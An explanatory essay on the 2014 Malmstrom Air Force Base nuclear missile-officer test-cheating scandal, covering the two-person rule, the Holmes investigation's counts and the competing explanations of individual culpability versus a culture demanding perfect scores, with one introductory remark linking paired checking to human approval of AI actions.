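# The 2014 Malmstrom missile-officer cheating scandal and what it shows about people who check each other in pairs

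## How missile crews worked in pairs and were tested alone

In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. The officers worked in crews of two, and each had a duty to catch the other's errors, but none of them had reported the cheating. Investigators came across it on officers' phones during a drug inquiry. The case raises the question of whether two people whose job is to check each other can end up covering for each other instead. That question matters wherever an institution relies on one person to check another, and would matter for any scheme in which two people must jointly approve what an AI system does.

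### A watch underground

In 2014 the Air Force had 450 Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles in silos on the northern plains, each able to carry a nuclear warhead to the other side of the world. Malmstrom, Minot in North Dakota and F.E. Warren in Wyoming each had one missile wing, the unit that ran the base's 150 missiles. A crew of two officers controlled ten missiles, so the whole force needed 45 crews at a time. This agrees with the Center for Public Integrity's count of 90 officers going underground every day.

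Malmstrom supplied fifteen of the crews from a force of between 190 and 200 launch officers. Lt. Gen. Stephen Wilson, who headed Air Force Global Strike Command, which was in charge of the missiles and bombers, put the number at roughly 200 in the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Two months earlier, a reporter had said "about 190" in the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room by Secretary James* (2014). Either number fits Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 missileers implicated in cheating scandal*, which describes 92 officers as almost half of the Malmstrom force. The three bases together had about 500 crew members, and Wilson said each typically stood eight watches a month.

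A launch crew consisted of a commander and a less experienced deputy, who stood a 24-hour watch together. Edward Warren, an officer at the Wyoming base from 2009 to 2013, described the routine in NPR's *Ex-Missile Crew Members Say Cheating Is Part Of The Culture*. He and his deputy drove out to what looked like a small ranch house. The launch control center, a fortified bunker with communications equipment, a bed and a toilet, was forty to sixty feet below it. The two officers had chairs on a metal rail in front of the launch panel. Their main job was to wait for an order from the president and, if it came, to launch quickly. Other former officers told NPR that they could launch within about a minute.

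Routine filled the hours instead. The officers could read, study, watch television or sleep, but they used a checklist for anything they did to the system. There were hundreds of checklists, including ones for launching a missile, admitting a maintenance crew to a silo and having lunch. Warren recalled that an officer had to have the correct one open for every action. This work suits a second checker well because both officers can look at the same page, and whether someone skipped a step is seldom a matter of opinion.

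A crew's commander and deputy were close in age and experience. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016) describes the usual career: a course of about 100 days at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then four years at a missile base, where a deputy could hope to become a commander after about two years. Fujii-Takamoto, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, drew heavily on the Holmes report, the investigation that Lt. Gen. James M. Holmes led for the service and completed on 26 February 2014. A missile squadron, the unit to which crews belonged, had very few majors and one or two lieutenant colonels, and these senior officers mostly handled administration. Lieutenants and captains ran the daily operations among themselves. So the person best placed to notice a deputy's mistake was another officer in his or her twenties who had recently been a deputy.

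### The two-person rule

The two-person rule is formally called the Two-Person Concept. The version in force at the time, set out in the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), was meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" affecting a nuclear weapon, its wider system or a certified critical component. The second person is there to prevent both incorrect acts, such as a tired officer throwing the wrong switch, and unauthorized ones, such as a saboteur throwing the right switch without orders.

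Under the instruction, units mark out no-lone zones, areas where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. To count toward the team, each person must be certified as personally reliable, know the task's safety requirements, have completed the relevant training and be assigned to the task. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", so someone who could not tell a right switch setting from a wrong one would not count.

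Team members must also act immediately to prevent or stop a wrong procedure, and they must report deviations at once to a supervisor. The instruction leaves it unclear whether a slip that a partner catches in time is a deviation that must be reported. This gap matters because an officer can protect the weapon by correcting a partner's slip but leave the wing unaware of it by not reporting it.

The definition of a violation is narrower than these duties. A violation occurs when someone is alone in a no-lone zone and could interfere with or damage a weapon or its system, even if no harm follows. Two competent officers who are both present but ignore each other's errors fail in their duty to intervene, yet they do not commit this kind of violation.

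The launch hardware reinforces the two-person rule. A launch takes two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, an online reference entry. In general terms, a launch therefore required both officers to agree, but their agreement was not enough. Intercontinental missiles need specific coded inputs before launch, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), and department policy forbids a deliberate launch except on emergency war orders (the messages and procedures that govern targeting and launch) or at the direction of competent authority. US Air Force doctrine also treats coded locks, personnel screening and the two-person concept as distinct safeguards.

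### Three written tests a month

Between watches, each launch officer took three written tests a month, one each on missile operations, code handling and emergency war orders. The war-orders tests, which NPR called "fiendishly complex", checked that officers knew when to launch. Each test had about 30 questions, according to Wilson. The pass mark was 90 percent, so an officer could miss at most three questions out of 30. An officer who failed came off watch and could return to duty after retraining and passing a retest.

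Each wing wrote its own tests on the procedures its crews had studied that month. Officers at Malmstrom and Minot might therefore face different questions on the same material, and answers from one base would have been little use at another. Crews prepared with a study packet, a practice test and a classroom session, as Fujii-Takamoto recounts from the Holmes report. The operations support squadron, a separate unit from the missile squadrons, then gave the test, and the crews came to regard its tests as imposed from outside. Neither the training nor the tests allowed for the extra knowledge a commander needed, so a new deputy and an experienced commander faced the same standard.

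Supervision was light. Senior officers took each test first, as a group, to judge whether it was reasonable and fair. After that they mostly stayed out of the classroom, because they thought their presence was disruptive and preferred to observe crews in the simulator. Officers could also bring their phones into the testing areas.

The monthly tests were officially training, meant to keep officers' skills fresh between the separate evaluations that qualified them for twelve months at a time. The crews saw them as more than training, partly because commanders used the scores when deciding promotions. One lieutenant at F.E. Warren told Michigan Public (2014) that a score of 90 made him "a D student" in his superiors' eyes.

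Besides taking written tests, officers practiced every month in the Missile Procedures Trainer, a mock-up of a launch control center, while instructors watched. Lowther (2015), who served on the Holmes investigation team, describes the trainer in *A year later* as a place for realistic practice. These sessions were the monthly measure closest to the job itself, since officers could practice a launch together at the panel. Wilson conceded in March 2014 that they too had "evolved into evaluations".

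### The duty to report

The certification of reliability came from the Personnel Reliability Program, which the Defense Department uses to screen and monitor everyone with access to nuclear weapons. People can lose that certification, and with it the right to do nuclear work, for drug or alcohol abuse, negligence, a conviction for a serious offense, or poor physical or mental health. According to the Center for Public Integrity, about 2,600 people a year lost their certification in the early 1990s, nearly 4 percent of the nuclear workforce. By 2007 the figure had fallen to around 310, or 1.83 percent. In 2013 fewer than 30 Air Force officers in critical bomber and missile posts lost theirs.

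Urine tests and court records reveal some of this, but for much of the rest, the program needs people to report on themselves and others. At the March Department of Defense briefing, Wilson said that after the cheating came to light, he had asked every crew member in the missile force for "potentially disqualifying information", which he described as their responsibility to disclose under the program. He wanted to know whether they knew of any test compromise or any test material that had changed hands, so an honest answer would have to include what an officer knew about colleagues. At the January Department of Defense briefing, Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, described a broader duty to report anything wrong that an officer sees, which officers can do anonymously through the inspector general.

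Preventing cheating in the classroom depended entirely on these duties, because the two-person rule covers only acts on weapons and their systems. An officer taking a test had no partner assigned to watch for dishonesty. The people most likely to know about cheating were fellow crew members, any of whom might share the next 24-hour watch with the person they reported.

### Checking, covering, tolerating and colluding

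It is easy to run several kinds of conduct together in a case like this one, and the evidence for each is different.

In mutual checking, two people look for each other's errors so that the errors are corrected or reported. Suppose a deputy skips a checklist step while letting a maintenance crew into a silo. The commander notices, and they go back and do it properly. On the next watch, the deputy catches a mistake the commander makes.

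Mutual cover means that two partners hide each other's errors or misconduct from the people who are supposed to know about them. For example, a commander might notice that the deputy skipped a step but tell the squadron that the crew followed procedure, and a week later the deputy might do the same for the commander.

Toleration is knowing of a colleague's misconduct and not reporting it, which a person can do alone and without taking any action. For example, an officer sees test answers on a friend's phone, doesn't use them, and tells no one.

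People who are supposed to check each other collude when they agree not to, whether or not they say so aloud. Veterans told the Center for Public Integrity that crews had long left blast doors open while they slept, despite the security risk. If two officers started a watch taking it for granted that the door would stay open and that neither would object, they were colluding, even if neither mentioned it.

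If somebody knew about a violation and nobody reported it, an investigator has evidence of toleration. To show mutual cover, the investigator also needs evidence that each person concealed the other's violations. To show collusion, the investigator needs some sign of an understanding between the two, which people rarely put in writing.

The Air Force had its launch officers work in pairs but graded them individually. Underground, a commander who saw the deputy about to make a mistake had to step in before it took effect, and what counted was that the crew got the procedure right. In the classroom, the wing wanted to know what each officer could do unaided, including what mistakes they would make. Fujii-Takamoto reports that investigators thought this mixed message led crew members to bring the teamwork of the field into the tests. A commander who pointed out a wrong answer before the deputy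 handed in the paper was making the same kind of correction the job required on watch, but on a test it hid the deputy's error from the people trying to find it.

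## What happened at Malmstrom from 2011 to 2014

Launch officers at Malmstrom texted each other answers to the monthly tests and sent photographs of test material. Investigators recovered messages dating from November 2011 to November 2013. An officer on the usual schedule would have taken more than 70 tests in that time. At the Department of Defense's March 2014 briefing, Wilson said officers had not shared answers to all of these tests. Some officers had taken part once, others perhaps many times.

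Phones made sharing answers easy, since one officer could text a whole group. Burns (2014) reported in *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* that the answers were for tests on emergency war orders. One message included a photograph of a classified answer, which Wilson declined to describe. Sending it from a personal phone may have been a crime in addition to the cheating, and it later affected who handled the cases.

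### From drug texts to test answers

In August 2013 the Air Force began a drug investigation at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Criminal investigators from its Office of Special Investigations examined the phones of two airmen there. They found messages to or from 11 other officers at several bases, including Malmstrom, according to the Associated Press (2015). The messages described drug use and led the investigators to phones belonging to launch officers at Malmstrom, which held test material.

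The Air Force made the cheating public at a press briefing on 15 January 2014 (U.S. Department of Defense, *Department of Defense Press Briefing on the Status of Air Force Investigations*, 2014). James said the Air Force had discovered it only "late in the weekend", which would mean 11 or 12 January. Agents had evidence that one officer had sent answers to 16 others. The Air Force then asked every launch officer at Malmstrom directly, and within days 17 more admitted that they at least knew about shared material. Gen. Mark Welsh, the Air Force chief of staff, said none of the 34 had reported it to their leaders.

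The Air Force took all 34 officers off watch and suspended their security clearances. Officials at first believed the cheating took place in August and September 2013, the dates given in Garamone's official news story, *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*. Analysis of the phones later put the start almost two years earlier. Holmes's team thought the cheating might have stayed hidden without the drug inquiry, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*.

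### How 34 suspects became 100

The Air Force produced four sets of figures between mid-January and late March 2014. They differ because investigators kept finding more people and cases moved between the criminal investigators and the officers' commanders.

| Date in 2014 | Officers implicated | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 34 | 1 sender, 16 recipients, 17 who admitted knowing |
| 30 January | 92 | Roughly 40 suspected of cheating, the rest of knowing |
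| 26 February (Holmes report) | 98 | 88 reviewed by Holmes (79 substantiated, 9 not); 10 kept by criminal investigators |
| 27 March | 100 | 91 under commanders (82 substantiated, 9 not); 9 kept by criminal investigators |

With all 92 officers off watch, Malmstrom's remaining launch officers stood ten watches a month instead of eight, and Wilson brought in staff officers to fill gaps.

The case counts changed little between February and March. The total rose by two and the number held by criminal investigators fell by one, so commanders had three more cases. The number of substantiated cases also rose by three, to the 82 reported in *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (Harper, 2014).

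Officials used the number 91 for two different groups. Garamone's *Air Force Relieves, Disciplines Officers in Cheating Scandal* (2014) reports that the Air Force disciplined 91 officers, which is the total of 100 minus the nine whom Holmes's team cleared. That count includes nine officers whose cases were still with criminal investigators, as if the Air Force had already decided them. Wilson's 91 were the officers under their commanders' authority, including the nine who had been cleared.

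Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* sorts the Holmes report's 79 substantiated cases by type of involvement. Thirty officers had received test information, 28 had both sent and received answers, nine had asked for answers and got them, four had only sent answers, and three had asked without success. Only five had known about the cheating without taking part.

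In January, Air & Space Forces Magazine had reported that roughly 40 of the 92 officers were suspected of cheating and that the rest had probably known and kept quiet. But by the end of February, 74 of the 79 had sent, received or requested material. These categories do not show how many used it, because an officer who ignored a group text containing answers could count as a recipient, as could one who memorized every answer. They do show that sharing was widespread, since 32 of the 79 had sent material to someone else.

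### How the Holmes investigation worked

Wilson appointed Holmes on 27 January and gave him 30 days. Holmes was vice commander of Air Education and Training Command, which was outside the missile force's chain of command but ran the training course at Vandenberg. The investigators made no findings about the course itself, according to Fujii-Takamoto, but they learned from focus groups that instructors there had led some students to expect help on tests at their first base.

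Holmes's team of seven had to decide, officer by officer, whether the evidence supported the allegations in the 88 cases that the criminal investigators had handed over. It also had to assess training, testing and leadership across the missile force. For that assessment, the team visited all three missile bases and Vandenberg, interviewed commanders, held focus groups with crew commanders and deputies, and surveyed missile officers. It organized its findings using a model that the psychologist James Reason had developed for studying accidents, which focuses on the conditions that made an error likely more than on the person who made it.

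Lowther told Burns that the investigators had examined evidence from the phones but could not interview the four central officers, all of whom had hired lawyers at the outset. The investigators could see who had texted whom, but the four never told them how the exchange began or why they kept it going. The report's discussion of motives therefore comes largely from other people in the missile force, many of whom had not cheated or had not been caught.

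Relying on phones probably also made the count too low, because officers who discussed a test in person would have left no record of it on their phones. The investigators looked into individual misconduct only at Malmstrom, although Wilson said that questions to crews at the other bases had turned up no cheating. Outsiders also have difficulty checking the team's conclusions about leaders, because the Air Force blacked out the leaders' testimony in the public version of the report.

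### The four "librarians"

The investigators called the four central officers "the librarians". Lowther told Burns that they "tended to be at the hub" of the exchanges. In late March three of them were still under criminal investigation, and commanders were disciplining the fourth. They are almost certainly not the same four officers who, according to the Holmes report, had only sent answers, because the report's breakdown left out the cases that the criminal investigators had kept, which very likely included three of the librarians.

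Wilson said three of the four had links to drugs, but Fujii-Takamoto, citing the Holmes report, puts the number at one and connects three of the four to sharing classified material over unsecured networks. Both counts could have been right when they were made, because Wilson spoke a month after Holmes finished and the criminal inquiry had continued. Of the nine cases that agents still held, eight concerned classified material and three concerned drugs, so at least two officers must have been under investigation for both.

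The drug inquiry had also grown. In January the Air Force counted two suspects at Malmstrom and one at F.E. Warren. The Associated Press' *Malmstrom nuclear officer charged in drug probe* (2014) later reported three at Malmstrom and one at F.E. Warren. Wilson's figure is probably better for late March, but it was a count of suspects, and no one had yet gone to trial.

### When commanders learned of it

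According to Fujii-Takamoto, criminal investigators told the Malmstrom wing commander in August 2013 about a possible breach of classified information that had come up in a drug inquiry. If so, the wing was warned about five months before the public knew, and messages about the tests continued for three months after the warning. James dates the discovery of the cheating to the second weekend of January 2014, and Burns also places it in early January.

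The cheating was more likely discovered in January than in August. Fujii-Takamoto took the August date from a newspaper article, and the drug investigation at Edwards also opened that month, so the two events may have been confused in the retelling. Even if agents warned the wing commander in August, a warning about classified information would not necessarily have revealed that officers were sharing test answers.

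What leaders lower down suspected is less clear. Wilson insisted that the leaders he held responsible "weren't aware that this was going on in any way", and Holmes's team concluded that no commander had known about the specific cheating. Yet 60.2 percent of the officers who answered the team's survey at least somewhat agreed that their squadron leaders were aware of improper behavior, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*. Another 10.4 percent skipped that question. One crew member told investigators that leaders had pretended for years not to see the cheating.

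The percentage makes the survey look like stronger evidence than it is. "Improper behavior" could cover more than cheating, and officers answered after the scandal had become national news, when some had reason to spread the blame. The investigators still took the answers as a sign that squadron leaders knew of misbehavior such as collaboration on tests. Some squadron leaders probably suspected that officers were helping each other, but there is no proof that any of them knew about the texts.

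### The leaders who lost their posts

On 27 March 2014 the Air Force announced that it had removed nine leaders at Malmstrom. They included the commander and deputy commander of the operations group, which oversaw the missile squadrons, and the commanders of all three missile squadrons and of the support squadron that gave the tests. The other three were the operations directors of the support squadron and one missile squadron, and the group's officer in charge of standards and evaluation. When a reporter asked Wilson whether this was basically the whole chain of command, he agreed.

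None of the nine had taken part in the cheating, but Wilson said they had failed to supervise their crews and should have known what was going on. Reporters pointed out that he had also blamed the missile force's troubles on commanders who micromanaged. He replied that a commander could know what was happening in a squadron without directing everyone's actions. The nine moved to staff jobs and could stay in the Air Force. Some received letters of admonishment, and a few received the more serious letters of reprimand.

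Col. Robert Stanley, the wing commander, resigned the same day and planned to retire. Holmes's team had singled out the group and squadron commanders, but Stanley accepted responsibility for everyone who worked for him. Days before the scandal broke, he had been in line for promotion to brigadier general. In a farewell letter quoted by Burns, he blamed the "extraordinarily selfish actions" of officers entrusted with nuclear weapons and wrote that "we let the American people down on my watch". The Air Force punished no generals over the cheating.

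### What happened to the officers who cheated

The Air Force charged the 79 officers under articles of military law that cover attempted offenses, dereliction of duty and conduct unbecoming an officer, Fujii-Takamoto writes. Wilson said the possible penalties ranged from a letter of counseling to a court-martial. Most officers received fairly light penalties. By February 2015, according to Lowther, 16 had received nonjudicial punishment, which a commander can impose without a trial and which in these cases included a reprimand and loss of pay. Most of the others received milder administrative action. One received only a written record of a verbal counseling, one left the Air Force before commanders could act, and four cases were still pending.

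Many of the officers returned to missile duty. In March 2014 the Flathead Beacon reported an estimate that 30 to 40 of the 82 officers with substantiated cases were eligible to retrain and return. Later that year, the paper reported, base officials said about two-thirds of the people involved in the investigation were back on watch or preparing to be recertified. That was well above the first estimate, even allowing for the nine officers whom investigators had cleared.

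The courts-martial that followed were for drugs, and all three defendants belonged to the same missile squadron at Malmstrom. A second lieutenant pleaded guilty in January 2015 to using ecstasy, and the judge ordered dismissal from the Air Force and a month in jail, according to Air Force Times' *Malmstrom officer found guilty of drug use* (2015). Investigators had also looked into cheating by this officer, but prosecutors did not charge the officer with it. The defense argued that senior officials had pressured commanders to prosecute by publicly demanding accountability and firing Malmstrom's leaders. The squadron commander testified that he had felt no such pressure, and the judge let the case go ahead.

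The Air Force charged two first lieutenants with drug offenses in April 2015. One pleaded guilty to using ecstasy in a deal that dropped other charges, including one for distributing cocaine, and received five months' confinement on the base. *Third Officer Dismissed from Air Force in Drug Case* (Tabish, 2015) describes this officer as the third from Malmstrom to be dismissed, so the other first lieutenant had already lost his commission.

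Those two may be among the four cases that Lowther listed as pending, since neither had been charged when he wrote. He did not identify the four, and the reporters who covered the drug cases did not say whether any of the defendants was a librarian. Neither Lowther nor the reporters said how the eight classified-material cases ended.

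## The view that a few officers and many silent witnesses were to blame

When the Air Force announced its findings in March 2014, its leaders put much of the blame on the four librarians and on officers who had known about the cheating and kept quiet. James also spoke of "systemic issues" in the missile force, and Wilson faulted commanders for demanding perfection. But both thought the scandal might never have happened if a handful of people had been absent or had acted differently.

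### The case for blaming individuals

Under questioning at the Department of Defense's March briefing, Wilson said the incident "probably" would never have happened if the Air Force had removed the four librarians. If they had served elsewhere, he said, "we might have been talking about this at another base". He also pointed to how many people they could reach by phone. The first exchange that agents found had 16 recipients, about 8 percent of the launch officers at Malmstrom. On this view, most of the others would have kept taking their tests honestly if nobody had offered them the answers.

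James said of the witnesses, "if one person had spoken up, this could have been very different". That had also been the main point of Stanley's resignation letter. In the full text, published in Salon's *Nuke missile base commander's resignation letter* (2014), he wrote that leaders could have acted immediately "had just one solitary airman spoken up for integrity". He acknowledged that peer pressure and the fear of becoming an outcast had kept people quiet, but he thought an honest officer should have been able to face rejection by "a few inadequate peers". On taking command a little over a year earlier, he had urged the wing never to let it be said that they "did nothing" in the face of evil. Stanley maintained that he knew nothing of the cheating until an investigator found it, according to Government Executive (2014). Altus Air Force Base's *The power of one* later used his letter as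 a lesson for other airmen.

The best evidence for this view is that the Air Force never implicated about half of the launch officers at Malmstrom, although they faced the same tests and commanders as the others. Pressure that everyone shared cannot explain why one officer asked for answers and another did not. The cheaters also had no obvious common background. Fujii-Takamoto writes that they had come through all three of the Air Force's routes to a commission (its academy, university training programs and officer training school). Holmes's team found no conclusive evidence that honor training had failed at any of the three.

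Wilson also defended the rest of the force, saying that 99.5 percent of the 25,000 people in Global Strike Command did their jobs with excellence every day. The 100 officers were 0.4 percent of that total, which roughly fits his figure, but they were about a fifth of the country's launch officers. Nearly all of the 25,000 worked with bombers or in maintenance, security and other jobs, and never took a launch officer's test.

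If the four caused the cheating, it should have been rare at Minot and F.E. Warren, where they were absent, and at Malmstrom before they arrived.

### How the Air Force searched the other bases

Officially, there was no evidence of cheating at the other two bases. Lowther told Burns that the team had interviewed launch officers and others there and found none. "Folks clearly crossed the line at Malmstrom," he said. Besides Wilson's question to every crew member in the missile force, Holmes's team asked focus groups at each base specific questions.

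Nobody searched phones at the other bases, however, and reporters raised this repeatedly at the March briefing. One said it was hard to believe that a cultural problem had produced cheating at only one of three wings. Wilson answered that "everybody has rights" and that investigators would have followed any message on a Malmstrom phone that led to another base.

Such a message is unlikely to have existed. Each wing wrote its own tests, so an officer at Malmstrom had little reason to text answers to a friend at Minot. A separate group at Minot could have cheated for years without leaving a trace on any phone in Montana. Fujii-Takamoto suggests that investigators looked into individual misconduct only at Malmstrom because the tests were local. This was a sensible way to trace one set of leaked answers, but it could not rule out leaks of other tests.

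Questioning crews was also a weak check, because an officer who truthfully answered yes could lose the right to do nuclear work or cause a friend to lose it. At Malmstrom, direct questioning in January produced only 17 admissions, which brought the total to 34. Yet 91 officers eventually had substantiated cases or remained under criminal investigation, so at least 57 of them were not among the first 34. Officers at Malmstrom also knew that agents were already reading their colleagues' messages, which gave them a reason to confess that officers elsewhere lacked.

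The lack of admissions at Minot and F.E. Warren is still some evidence against widespread cheating there. If half of either wing had been trading answers by text, one of the roughly 300 officers there might well have said so. Smaller or less organized cheating could easily have escaped notice. In April 2013, a Pentagon advisory group led by retired Gen. Larry Welch gave the nuclear Air Force a broadly favorable assessment (PBS NewsHour, 2014). Officers at Malmstrom had by then been texting each other answers for well over a year.

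### Accounts from other bases and earlier years

NPR reached eight former missile officers who had served over several decades, and seven admitted to some kind of cheating. One of them, Edward Warren, said he had seen a lot of it at F.E. Warren Air Force Base. As a deputy he got help from senior officers, and as a commander he made sure that junior ones did not fail. In July 2014 the Air Force still did not publicly acknowledge any cheating outside Malmstrom, according to NPR's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch The Grades* (2014).

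Seven out of eight cannot be used to estimate how common cheating was. Even if NPR had picked the eight former officers at random, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 47 percent to almost 100 percent. Former officers who agree to discuss a cheating scandal with a reporter may also be more likely than others to have cheated, or to resent the system they left. And "some kind of cheating" ranged from telling a junior officer to look again at question 5 to hiding answers in a flight suit.

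Other accounts go back further. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, told PBS NewsHour that copying had been widespread for decades. He said he had known hundreds of officers on active duty and "all of them cribbed at one time or another". Brian Weeden described his years at Malmstrom in NPR's *Air Force Proficiency Cheating* (2014). Time interviewed a launch officer and instructor who left the Air Force in 2011 and did not give his name or base.

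| Period | Base | Former officer | Practices he described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Malmstrom | Bruce Blair | Looking over each other's shoulders |
| 2001–2004 | Malmstrom | Brian Weeden | Tips about hard questions; commanders checking deputies' tests before they handed them in |
| 2009–2013 | F.E. Warren | Edward Warren | Senior officers checking juniors' answers and pointing out questions to watch |
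| Until 2011 | Not given | Unnamed instructor | Answer keys passed on paper and by phone; filling in tests for colonels |

Weeden and Blair spoke to several outlets, so counting news stories overstates the number of independent witnesses. Blair also thought the Minuteman mission was obsolete and wanted the missiles gone, which gave him some reason to portray the force as troubled, but he praised the current officers as just as capable as his own generation. Weeden and Edward Warren both described their own cheating, which makes them more credible, although both had left the Air Force and no longer risked punishment.

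Weeden's account is the most useful because he separated different kinds of cheating. He told NPR that hints and tips were common in his time: "Not everybody was doing it, but just about everybody was aware". He knew of no case of officers sharing a full set of answers. In a newspaper report that Gawker reposted, he called sharing answers "much more rare" than tips. Another former officer, quoted anonymously in the same report, guessed that "maybe 5 percent" of officers took no part.

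That guess seems to conflict with the official count, in which about half of Malmstrom's officers were never implicated. The two figures probably cover different behavior. Investigators mainly looked for test material on phones, while the former officer seems to have meant any help at all, including a commander's glance at a deputy's paper. Both could be roughly right if nearly everyone gave or accepted a little help and about half the wing was involved in sharing test material.

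The instructor who spoke to Time gave an account that challenges the division between a few cheating officers and many silent witnesses. He remembered officers who took a test early writing out full answer keys, or just the number of As, Bs, Cs and Ds, for those who took it later. He left in 2011, the year of the earliest text message that investigators recovered at Malmstrom, so he was probably describing an older practice. He said some colonels realized that crews were cheating and introduced several versions of each test, mostly by reordering the questions. Time also reported that more officers failed when higher headquarters sent its own tests and people to give them. That would be strong evidence of cheating if anyone had published the failure rates, though officers might also have failed because the questions were unfamiliar.

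Even an officer who was caught might escape punishment. In The Week's *The Air Force still doesn't get it*, a former officer recalls that a proctor confronted him about looking at someone else's test, and he denied it. He thought the proctor might have mentioned the incident to the unit's commander, but nothing happened to him.

Tony Carr, a recently retired Air Force officer, drew a similar conclusion from the ranks of the accused. He told the Associated Press that three-quarters of them were lieutenants, so they were "probably not pioneers" and had more likely adopted standards they found on arrival. The proportion alone does not prove much, because most launch officers were lieutenants or junior captains, and a newcomer could have picked up the habit from the librarians as easily as from an older custom. The stronger support for Carr's argument comes from people like Weeden, who remembered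 the custom from a decade earlier.

### What officers told Holmes's team

Holmes's surveys and focus groups have one advantage over the press interviews, because the investigators chose whom to ask. The focus groups showed that some trainees left Vandenberg expecting help on tests. Edward Warren gave NPR a similar account of 2009, when one of his instructors took him aside and warned him that people cheated at the bases. That was two years before the first recovered text message. Vandenberg trained officers for all three wings, so it is hard to see how four officers in Montana could have created that expectation.

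Many crew members at Malmstrom believed that test sharing was widespread and that the rewards justified the risk, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Focus group comments matched the survey answers about squadron leaders. One participant described a "culture of compromises" that leaders knew about and tolerated. Another told investigators that "our squadron leadership was just another generation of cheaters". These are opinions about what other people did and knew, and the officers may have been repeating gossip, but the comments make it hard to believe that crews saw answer sharing as a small clique's secret.

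The survey also gives some support to the official view. Officers at Malmstrom had significantly less confidence in the ethics and fairness of their tests than officers at the other two bases. This may mean testing at Malmstrom really was worse. But the survey took place after the scandal had broken, and Fujii-Takamoto notes that officers at Malmstrom may by then have been more willing to admit to problems. Officers at Minot and F.E. Warren had good reason to be guarded, because they had just seen half of another wing taken off watch duty. Both effects would make the gap look larger than it was.

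Surveys and focus groups found similar attitudes to testing at all three bases, and the investigators acknowledged that the problem extended across the missile force. Shared attitudes are weaker evidence of cheating than shared practices would be, because officers can resent a test and still take it honestly. But together with Edward Warren's account, they make some cheating at F.E. Warren likely. There is little evidence either way for Minot.

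### How many people only watched

James divided the implicated officers into those who cheated and those who knew and said nothing. By the time she spoke, only five of the 79 officers with substantiated cases in the Holmes report fell into the second group. Even if all 30 officers who had only received material ignored it, at most 35 of the 79 were bystanders. The rest could not have reported the cheating without exposing their own part in it. Some officers whom the Air Force never implicated probably also knew about the cheating, since knowing about a text exchange leaves no record on a phone.

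James was probably right that a single report could have ended the cheating. Once agents had one officer's messages in January, the number of implicated officers rose from 34 to 92 in about two weeks. An anonymous tip to the inspector general could have started the same process a year or more earlier. Stanley's belief that his leadership team would have acted immediately is harder to accept, because former officers described colonels and proctors who overlooked cheating.

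But it is strange that nobody made that report in two years. If each of the 91 officers had independently had a 5 percent chance of reporting the cheating at some point, the probability that all of them would stay silent would have been 0.95^91, or less than 1 percent. So either almost nobody at Malmstrom would have considered reporting a colleague, or each officer's decision depended on what the others did. In both cases the silence was a feature of the group, and a lack of individual courage does not explain how it came about.

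### What the four officers explain

The librarians' group texts do explain how the answers spread so fast and so far. A commander checking a deputy's paper could help only one person at a time, and a paper answer key had to pass from hand to hand. A group text reached a dozen or more officers at once, including people the sender might not see that week. It also left a record, which is why this episode came to light after decades of whispered tips had gone undetected.

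Why so many officers wanted the answers is a separate question. Twelve of the 79 had asked for test material. There were only four librarians, so at least 28 of the 32 officers who had passed material on were not librarians. Some of them may only have forwarded what a librarian had sent them, but they still chose to do so, and they put their own careers at risk.

Wilson's claim is therefore plausible if "this incident" means the text messages, but much less plausible if it means cheating in general. Even without the four, some new deputies would have come to Malmstrom from Vandenberg expecting help with their tests, and would probably have found a commander willing to give it.

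## The view that the demand for perfect scores caused the cheating

Holmes's team traced the demand for test answers to the way commanders used the tests. Although 90 percent was enough to pass, many officers believed that anything below 100 would hurt their careers. The investigators blamed leaders for that belief, and that belief became the Air Force's main explanation for the scandal. In late January 2014, James called it a "very terrible irony" that the officers "didn't cheat to pass" but cheated because they felt driven to score 100 (Department of Defense, *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room*, 2014).

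### How passing stopped being enough

Lt. Col. Barry Little, who headed training, told NPR that "Perfection is the standard" had been a tag line in the missile force for 40 years. Leaders repeated it more forcefully after two embarrassments at Minot. In 2007 airmen there mistakenly loaded nuclear weapons onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana, and in 2008 a missile crew fell asleep while holding outdated launch codes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's report on the sleeping crew said Air Force leaders had promised to tolerate nothing less than perfection in managing nuclear materials.

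Perfection is a sensible aim when moving a warhead, but Holmes's team objected to commanders applying it to everything their crews did, including classroom tests. Inspectors came from several levels of the Air Force, from the Department of Energy and from foreign governments, and Fujii-Takamoto writes that a commander whose unit failed an inspection typically lost the post. Commanders pressed for high test scores because they took them as a sign that their units were ready for inspection.

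Crews also had evidence that passing might not keep them on duty. In April 2013 the Air Force took 17 launch officers at Minot off duty after they received a poor but passing grade in missile crew operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Systemic Problems* (2014). Most returned after a few months of retraining.

Scores were also useful for ranking officers. The Air Force promotes people by comparing them with their peers, but a launch crew that does its job perfectly produces no visible result to compare. A squadron commander could tell two officers apart mainly by their mistakes, and a test average was an easy number to put in a performance report. Holmes's team found that an officer who failed a test would probably not become an instructor or evaluator, and that one who already held such a post could lose it. These posts got officers out of the launch control center and helped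 them get promoted. None of the commanders the team interviewed admitted to demanding high scores, though they said other leaders did.

Once the scores counted, the monthly tests stopped working as training. James told reporters that people in training should be able to make mistakes and learn from them, but launch officers felt they could never make one. The investigators found that crews had come to see pointing out their own errors as counterproductive. A deputy who did not understand a procedure therefore had a reason to keep quiet in class, and the deputy's commander had more reason to help during the test.

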